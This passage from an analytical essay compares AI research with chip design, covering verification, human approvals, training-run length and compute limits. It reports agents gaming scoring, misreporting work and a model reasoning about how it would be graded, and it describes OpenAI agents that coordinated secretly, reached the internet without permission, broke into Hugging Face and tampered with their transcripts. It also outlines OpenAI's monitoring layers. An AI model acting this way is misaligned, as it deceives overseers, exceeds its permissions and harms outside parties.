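Few companies meet Tan's standard. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the 320 respondents on chip projects reported success with their first silicon, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Earlier surveys found 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. But Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, so the longer trend is uncertain.

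Suppose an extra week of checking a chip design lowers the chance of a four-month delay by ten percentage points. That week saves 12 days on average, so the caution is still worthwhile even if the masks are free. If a failed AI experiment wastes only five hours, a week of checking that lowers the chance of failure by the same amount saves 30 minutes on average, so the team should just run the experiment.

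A wrong result from a small experiment does little harm until someone relies on it. If the result shapes the recipe for a frontier training run, the mistake could waste months of computing time. Starting such a run is therefore one of the two closest counterparts to tape-out, along with releasing a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo what people have already done with it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can't take them back.

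Most steps in AI research are far from either decision, so a company can be very careful at a few points and move quickly everywhere else. A chip team has to get the whole design right at once.

### Checking without a reference answer

Mistakes may be harder to find in research, though. Chip engineers can compare a design with a reference model that gives the expected output. Research software sometimes has a reference too. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight such projects, mostly in biology. In one, agents helped rewrite STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 pieces from yeast, and the results agreed more than 99.8% of the time.

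Such comparisons can miss errors. In another project, an agent rewrote a package of statistical methods and introduced errors that were hard to see in the output. In one method, it inverted a control parameter, using 1/x instead of x. The calculation also had a separate bug that earlier comparisons had missed. Researchers found it only when they ran the method on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers.

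A new finding about AI models may have no known answer to check it against. If a different mixture of training data raises a mathematics score by two points, nobody can look up the true gain. The score also depends on how the developer runs the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published the highest score the model reached at any effort setting, and Fortune (2026) points out that several numbers could count as accurate. Some experts also wonder whether AI companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. Such reruns can mislead a company's own researchers as well as its customers. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

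A finding can also be correct in a small experiment but bring no clear gain in a large model, as happened with the agents' weak-to-strong method. Checking the small experiments more carefully would not have revealed this, because the results were correct at that scale. Chan and colleagues think it is still unsettled how much small experiments can reveal about frontier models, although developers can already make some predictions from very small experiments.

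Chips are harder to check than this contrast suggests. Siemens EDA found that firmware, security and power problems now contribute to failed chips alongside logic errors. Many of these problems involve interactions between parts of the system, which a specification may not cover fully. Researchers, unlike chip designers, can also check a result by repeating a small experiment with ten random seeds overnight. An agent that skips this check, as Claude often did in *TasteVal*, may only need an instruction to run it.

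### Code that passes its tests

AI systems already do some of the checking. Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so an AI reviewer is useful as a second check.

The result doesn't show that Claude could replace the human reviewers. Suppose engineers catch 90 of every 100 bugs. Claude would catch about three of the other ten, but the analysis doesn't show how many of the 90 Claude would catch alone. It also gives no figure for false alarms, which take up engineers' time. A bug that brings down a website is also easier to recognise afterwards than one that makes a bad research idea look good.

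Automated tests have a different weakness, because code can pass them and still be unacceptable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI models real bug reports from open-source projects and runs tests on their fixes. Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 fixes by AI without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

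Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those style faults matter in the shared code that trains every model, but less in an experiment that a researcher will run once and throw away.

To adjust its results, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, and METR therefore counted a 34% approval rate for a model as 50% of the human standard. Human approval is partly a matter of opinion, so no automated reviewer could agree with every maintainer.

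The study probably understates what agents can do now. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model also had only one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected change. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

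OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because of growing contamination, the leak of test material into models' training data. A model can score high on a contaminated test because it has seen the answers. So even if models now write better code, passing this benchmark is weaker evidence of it than before.

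Outside AI companies, people often skip the review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how coding agents fix slow software, cites research showing that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub get no human review. It also cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's later quality. Projects can move faster by checking less, but they can't judge the quality of the work by counting accepted changes.

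### Agents that misreport their work

A checker also needs an honest account of what happened. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the known weaknesses of current AI systems. Agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, for example, cheated by trying to game the scoring.

In a more serious case inside OpenAI, the company gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done, so anyone who relied on those transcripts alone could have reached the wrong conclusion.

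AI agents can misreport results without any intention to deceive. Philip Ewels, who led one of the biology software projects, called the agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss." Ewels never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built a separate set of tests instead. Chip engineers similarly check a synthesis tool's output with a separate program. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that these engineers use AI widely but worry about incorrect results and poor explanations.

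A second AI model helps as a checker only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to 10%, which is a reason to combine different models, ordinary software and human spot checks.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which the model reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A chip can also fail under conditions that nobody tried, but it does not perform better because it recognises that an engineer is testing it.

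After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring. Simple detectors watch the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts people, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This monitoring causes little delay unless there is an alert, but it takes computing power away from other work.

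### Approvals that people keep by choice

People still do some checks because agents are bad at them. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Better models will probably take over many of these. But a company can leave approvals to people no matter how good its models become. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

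On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The policy had committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and many of the model's training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers moved them there. On August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to gather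 evidence that the model would behave as intended. This closely resembles sign-off in chip design, because people demanded more evidence before committing to the expensive step.

The restrictions left few processors idle. In the week after August 7, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Based on these figures, the Astra-class share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

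So a hold on one model doesn't stop the rest of a company's research. It may still slow the most important part, since experiments on weaker models can't fully replace work on the strongest one. Figures for computing power don't measure how much the researchers learned. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August restrictions began. The approval process took time, but much less than a chip team loses when it must have a chip manufactured again.

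There are good reasons to keep people in charge of these decisions, even if doing so adds a few weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that as people step back from AI research, they could lose both the chance and the expertise to notice problems. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could also pass those goals on to its successor. A company that lets such a system approve the next model would be relying on the judgment it needs to check.

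Outsiders may be able to do some of the checking. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. But readers may still have to take much of the evidence on trust, as they do with the redacted assessment that METR published in November.

A chip company that skips sign-off is likely to lose money within months, when faulty chips come back from the factory. An AI company that approves a model too quickly may face no penalty, and it may get ahead of its rivals. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which suggests that these choices depend heavily on competition. The law could require some checks. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluations of AI systems before companies use them internally.

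### Faster checking and less checking

In the 100-week project, agents that check results as well as people do, but ten times faster, would cut the total from 46 weeks to 28. The table also shows two less straightforward cases.

| Who checks | Choosing and designing (weeks) | Implementing | Checking | Waiting | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 46 | 2.2 |
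| Agents, ten times faster and equally good | 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Agents, with people keeping the approvals | 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 20 | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| Agents, with hasty checks (average) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 2.7 |

The third row is based on the assumption that approvals took two of the original 20 weeks of checking. Having people continue to give these approvals adds less than two weeks, so a company can have most of the speed and most of the human control. It would add more time if people had to repeat much of the agents' checking before they felt able to approve anything.

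In the last row, the agents save time by checking less. One attempt in four rests on a false result, which the team discovers only at the end, so it has to start again. The average project takes 37.3 weeks, compared with 28 if no attempt failed and 46 with human checking. Hasty checking would be slower than human checking only if more than about 39% of attempts failed, so a team that considers only its schedule has a strong reason to check less.

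But the calculation assumes that the team eventually finds every mistake. If it misses one, later projects will build on the false result, and the time they lose won't appear in this project's schedule. The mistake may also harm other people. If OpenAI dropped its new monitoring, it would free about a sixth of the computing power it now uses to run and monitor the models involved, but it might not notice any loss until its agents broke into another company.

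## Waiting for fabrication and waiting for training runs

When agents do the choosing, implementing and checking, the 100-week project takes 28 weeks, 20 of which are spent waiting. Chip designers have the same problem, because better design tools never removed the months a chip spends in the factory. The longest waits in AI research are about as long, but most are far shorter, and developers have some control over the length of the longest ones.

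### Inside the factory

A finished design takes roughly six months to come back as a chip, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*, which relays Reuters reporting on OpenAI's plans with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Another Reuters story, in Taipei Times (2025), gives a range of three to six months for a chip that Meta designed. If the first version fails, engineers have to find the fault and then wait another three to four months, Wong and colleagues estimate. Siemens EDA's survey showed that most projects go through this.

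Most of the time goes into preparing masks and processing wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory makes chips. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a new AI chip, says masks for the most advanced processes typically take two to three months. Wang cites industry figures from 2021 that put wafer processing at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. The midpoints of the ranges for advanced chips, about 11 weeks for masks and 17 for processing, add up to a little over six months.

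Extra engineers can't shorten the 17 weeks, because the factory builds a chip in layers, each on top of the last. TSMC's 3-nanometre process has well over 1,000 steps, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. A wafer that gets through 1,000 steps in 17 weeks averages less than three hours per step, including time spent queuing for machines. A customer can pay substantially more for faster manufacturing, which may get its wafers to the front of the queues, but they still have to go through every step.

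Adding machines mostly increases the number of wafers a factory can process, but each wafer still takes almost as long. SemiAnalysis estimated that a factory with ten extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns and cost $150 million each, could process only about 15,000 of these wafers a month. Twenty machines could process twice as many, but each wafer would still need its 30 to 35 exposures, one after another.

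NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys reported that better software made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times as fast, but Wang points out that the factory did not speed up to match. Even if mask preparation took no time, the 17 weeks of processing would remain. Wang sees room for improvement in scheduling, inspection and keeping machines running, so processing time has not reached a physical minimum. But new processes have been adding steps. SemiAnalysis reports that processing took about three months on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and takes much longer on the 3-nanometre one.

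Fabrication therefore limits how much AI can speed up chip development. OpenAI spent nine months designing Jalapeño, and fabrication typically takes another six, which makes 15 months in total. If AI cut the design time to nothing, a chip like this would still take six months, so development would be only 2.5 times as fast.

### Minutes, days and months

Most AI experiments are much quicker than this. The training runs in the weak-to-strong study, for example, took under two hours. Some improvements don't involve training. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an agent can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

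Frontier training runs are the main exception. Chan and colleagues say these runs can take three months or more, which is about as long as a wafer spends in the factory. But researchers test most ideas in small experiments and combine the successful ones in the next large run. A chip team can simulate its design as often as it likes, but it has no product until the factory has finished.

Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. Samples of Jalapeño were running AI models in OpenAI's lab in June 2026, but the company planned to install the first chips in data centres only by the end of the year. By contrast, a software change that doubles a model's speed can benefit every agent that uses the model as soon as the company installs the change.

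### Ways to shorten or avoid a long run

During training, a model processes a batch of data, and the software measures the model's errors and adjusts its parameters slightly. Each adjustment starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the adjustments have to happen in order. If a run needs a million adjustments and each takes eight seconds, the run will last about 93 days.

More chips can shorten the run by sharing the work on each batch. If four times as many chips cut each adjustment to two seconds, the run would take 23 days. But the chips have to exchange results after every batch, and eventually this takes so much time that adding more chips helps little. Larger batches reduce the number of adjustments, but only up to a certain size. Once both limits are reached, the run can get shorter only if the chips become faster or the training method improves.

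Epoch AI estimates that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so in a year, a run that now takes three months could take one month on the same chips. Developers have mostly used the savings to train better models, since the longest runs have become longer.

Developers can also avoid some long runs by predicting their results from small ones, as in the "wind tunnel" experiments described earlier. These forecasts replace the long runs a team would otherwise need to compare its options, though they don't shorten the final run. If each full-scale run took three months, trying five training recipes one after another would take 15 months, while small runs might identify the best one in days.

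Developers can also avoid a long run by continuing to improve a model after its main training. This post-training can include reinforcement learning, practice on particular kinds of task and better tools. A company doesn't have to wait three months between models. In 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A three-month run that began after the first release would not have finished in time, so OpenAI must have improved an existing model or started a new run before that release. But Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far post-training or more efficient training can make up for long runs.

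Starting runs before earlier ones finish also has a limit. A company that started a three-month run every month would get a new model every month, just as a chip factory ships wafers continuously. But researchers could apply what they learned from a finished model only to a run that had not yet started, and that run would take three months to produce results.

### How long a run is worth waiting for

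In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated from 38 models that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It forecast that runs would stop getting longer around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months is a poor use of chips. A longer run has to start earlier to finish on the same date, so it uses older algorithms and hardware. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had used the same argument to put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

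A short calculation gives almost the same nine months. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date and that its algorithms and chips stay as they were when it began. A run of L years does more computing the longer it lasts, but its technology is L years old by the end. If technology improves at a rate g, the useful training is proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

The best length L for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is about 8.6 months. With these numbers, an 18-month run would be only about 5% better than a three-month run that finished on the same day.

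The best length for a training run also depends on the pace of research. If AI agents made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month, because longer runs would miss too many improvements. Chip fabrication doesn't get shorter in this way, because a wafer needs all its steps however fast the rest of the industry is moving. The calculation is too strict in one respect, since Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run with some engineering effort. If they could also adopt new algorithms partway through, they would have less reason to keep runs short.

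It is too early to say whether the 2027 forecast was right. Its central date is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend has continued, the longest runs should now take about seven and a half months. Chan and colleagues still wrote "3 months or more" in September 2026, but their source was Epoch AI's forecast from the year before, not a new measurement. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report how long their main training and their reinforcement learning take, which would show whether runs are still getting longer.

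### Results that only come at full scale

Small experiments can't replace every long run, because some ideas show their value only in large models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, which brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with only a little.

Long runs can also depend on each other. If researchers need to see how one frontier model turned out before designing the next, two three-month runs will take at least six months, no matter how many chips the company has.

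In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, applies the same reasoning to research in general. Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply or quickly. However many engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

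Researchers could not avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. With today's technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and the best choice often depends on the last result.

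Very large numbers of AI researchers would also be hard to coordinate, because they would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they found. Copies of one model have an advantage here because they can share code and experiment logs without years of education, but they also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

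Full automation would greatly increase the supply of research labour. In Trammell's model, what happens next depends on how fast the methods for dividing up and coordinating research improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply grows, they don't hold research back, and the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still apply.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
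- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress won't keep accelerating.

Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case is realistic, and proposes an experiment. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much the agents gain from better coordination tools.

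Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training runs and other slow processes would hold back AI progress. So someone who cites chip fabrication as a precedent can point to three-month training runs, but can't yet show that they would slow research as much as fabrication slows chip development.

### The time between rounds

The effect of a wait also depends on how much each round of research achieves. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "generation time" for the length of one round of the feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. It can range from seconds for a new scaffold to months for better training methods and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines.

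Ord asks what it would take for AI capability to pass every finite level by some fixed date, as it does in some mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. If A(n) is the capability after n rounds, the next round gives:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here f is the improvement that a system of that capability can make. Each round adds only a finite amount, however fast f grows, so capability can pass every level by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. This requires the rounds to get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would take two years in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also get shorter, but their total grows without limit.

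A minimum wait rules out this kind of explosion. Suppose the first round takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but no round can be shorter than a three-month training run. The rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 months and so on, so five finish in the first four years, whereas infinitely many would finish in that time without the minimum.

Progress could still be very fast. In the example, there are four rounds a year after the first four years. If each round doubled capability, AI systems would become 16 times as capable every year. Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress will follow roughly this path, speeding up while automation shortens the rounds, continuing at a high but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally leveling off. Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. A constant tenfold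 speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

Developers probably can't avoid the minimum by relying on the shortest loops. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold might make some gains, but Ord expects it would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. AI systems might also make training faster, which Ord discusses in connection with Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Ord expects these gains to reach a limit as well, though nobody knows whether a round would then take months or days.

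### The 100-week project with less waiting

If better methods halved the 20 weeks of waiting, the project would take 18 weeks instead of 28 and run at 5.6 times its original speed.

Whether that is realistic depends on what the team is waiting for. If the team spends all 20 weeks waiting for small experiments, agents as efficient as Opus 5.5 was in *TasteVal* would cut the wait to 8.7 weeks, slightly less than half. But if 13 of those weeks go to a training run that the team can neither shorten nor avoid, halving the other seven would still leave 16.5 weeks of waiting.

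| Case | Work (weeks) | Waiting (weeks) | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting unchanged | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Waiting halved, except for a 13-week run | 8 | 16.5 | 24.5 | 4.1 |
| All waiting halved | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5.6 |
| All waiting halved, work ten times faster again | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| All waiting halved, instant work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting takes up more than half of the 18-week project. Making the agents ten times faster again would still save about seven weeks. After that, waiting would make up 93% of the project, and even infinitely fast agents would save less than one more week. To go much faster, the team would have to run fewer or shorter experiments.

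## Computing power for experiments as a limit

Faster agents also need more chips. The 100-week project relied on chips being free whenever the team had an experiment ready, but a company has a limited number. Suppose it can run 50 experiments at a time and each takes a day. If its agents come up with 500 promising experiments a day, 450 of them have to wait. With twice as many chips, the company could run 100 a day, even if each still took a day. So the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, in addition to the limit that training time puts on how soon a result can arrive.

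Computing power would remain a limit even if agents did all the choosing, coding and checking, so it is harder to dismiss than the bottlenecks in human work. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 named computing power as a possible limit on automated AI research, and only five named data. Some saw it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others saw it as a possible barrier to explosive growth.

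AI companies use most of their research computing for work other than the final training of their products. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, training data written by AI models, and other research. The smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax spent 12.3% and 22.6% on final runs.

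The number of ideas the other $4.5 billion could test depends on how big a useful test has to be. OpenAI could have paid for 900 tests at $5 million each, about 1% of the cost of the final runs, or 900,000 tests at $5,000 each. A large workforce of agents would use up the 900 tests almost immediately, but might struggle to think of 900,000 worth running.

### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

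Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to make an output. In this case, the inputs are research labour (L), from people or AI systems, and experiment compute (C). A common version that gives both the same weight is:

R = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is the pace of research, and R, C and L all start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power, and a company wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible. It will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

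Now multiply labour by 100 and leave compute at 1. If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, then ρ is ½:

R = (½ × 1 + ½ × 10)² = 30.25

If substitution is hard, with σ = 0.5, then ρ is −1:

R = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98

In the hard case, the labour term is close to zero but the compute term is still ½, so research can never go twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a process in which half of the time can't be shortened.

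| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any elasticity σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but when σ is close to 1, the ceiling is too high to matter much at first. When σ is exactly 1, the formula takes the form Redwood Research used, with exponents on labour and compute and no ceiling.

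The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. With those weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, a hundred times the labour would make research 4.6 times as fast, compared with 10 times under equal weights.

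The five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 considered a more extreme case, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the labour. They estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. With equal weights, that range fits elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.93. The match is rough because the scenario let computing power keep growing at its usual rate.

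### What the companies' own choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies had bought. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

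The baseline model measures raw compute, so it treats an hour on a given chip as equally useful whatever the size of the company's largest models. Compute became far cheaper over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that wages shrank as a share of their spending. This is consistent with compute and labor being easy to substitute for each other, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

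The alternative model counts near-frontier experiments, meaning tests whose size keeps up with the company's largest training runs. These became more expensive because frontier runs grew faster than compute prices fell. If compute gets ten times cheaper while frontier runs grow a thousandfold, a test at 1% of frontier scale costs a hundred times as much as before. Companies kept paying for these experiments with a growing share of their budgets, which suggests they had no good substitute. The model's estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. A true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

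If labour and computing power are weighted equally, a hundred times as much labour would make research about 35 times as fast under the baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between them, but no faster if that elasticity were zero. The same data support both results, and which one is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's other research computing that year cost more than nine times as much as its final runs, though the press report may have defined training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed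 over time. The frontier-experiments model would be affected most, because the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

When Whitfill and Wu varied the sample and methods, the baseline elasticity ranged from 0.89 to 2.77. The 0.89 came from a different way of calculating compute prices. A ceiling appears when the elasticity is below 1, so even the more optimistic model does not reliably rule one out.

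An elasticity of zero is also hard to believe. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the computing power, so better decisions can replace some computing power, at least in small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good, which leaves out this kind of gain.

Both later helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". The paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so AI agents could stand in for some of the people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

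Some of the tools for such experiments exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that deducts from a research agent's budget when the agent generates data, trains models or evaluates them, and stops the agent when the budget runs out. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping the problem the same. But Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an improvement found at small scale also works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

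### Getting more research from the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that computing power probably sets a high ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research. Estimates from other industries imply that unlimited labour would make research between 2 and 100 times as fast. The elasticity of substitution that economists found for American manufacturing, about 0.7, would put the ceiling near 6. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of at least 32.

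Forethought has good reason to distrust the figures from manufacturing. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. But the lack of data on such changes also weakens Forethought's own range, which rests largely on its judgment and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

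AI agents could choose and run experiments better. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how agents used processors on nine research tasks, using a simulated processor that replayed recorded runs. Necessary work took up 52% of the processor time and unnecessary work 22%, while the processor sat idle for the other 26%. Without the unnecessary work and idle time, the processor could do 1.9 times as much useful work. That figure probably overstates the usual gain, because the study kept only tasks on which the waste persisted.

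If the two gains didn't overlap, a company that achieved both this 1.9-fold gain and the 2.3-fold gain from better choices in *TasteVal* would get about 4.4 times as much research from its chips. Both gains have limits, though. A processor can't be in use more than 100% of the time, and once every experiment is well chosen, further progress requires more experiments. The number required may keep growing, because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

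Borrowing good ideas doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from the leading companies which methods work, yet they spend much more on experiments than on final training. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

Smaller tests would help more if they were reliable. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) concluded that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing power to show their value. A reader of the LessWrong version replied that researchers had discovered three of those advances, including the Transformer, in tiny experiments. Each experiment took about as much computation as one modern graphics processor does in an hour, roughly a ten-millionth of a frontier training run. In the reader's view, a small test only has to show that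 an idea will help at large scale, even if it doesn't show the full benefit.

That is a fair point, but these three ideas are the ones that succeeded. Researchers also tried ideas that looked good in small tests and failed in large ones, and only larger tests could tell them apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A company that ran only small tests could therefore miss much of the progress. But researchers may have favoured methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they might look for different methods.

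A third reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and neither would limit the other for long.

Better algorithms allow more experiments only if experiments on models of the same ability remain useful. If the company spends the savings on a more capable frontier model, and its experiments have to grow with that model, the number of experiments stays the same. This is why better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model. Forethought objects that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments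 has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down. This is good evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a looser one, since the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Some improvements need few experiments. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, uses little computing power and is limited more by a shortage of talent. Agents could also write better instructions and tools for existing models, or produce training data. Forethought argues that a shortage of computing power would stop an acceleration only if it blocked all such routes.

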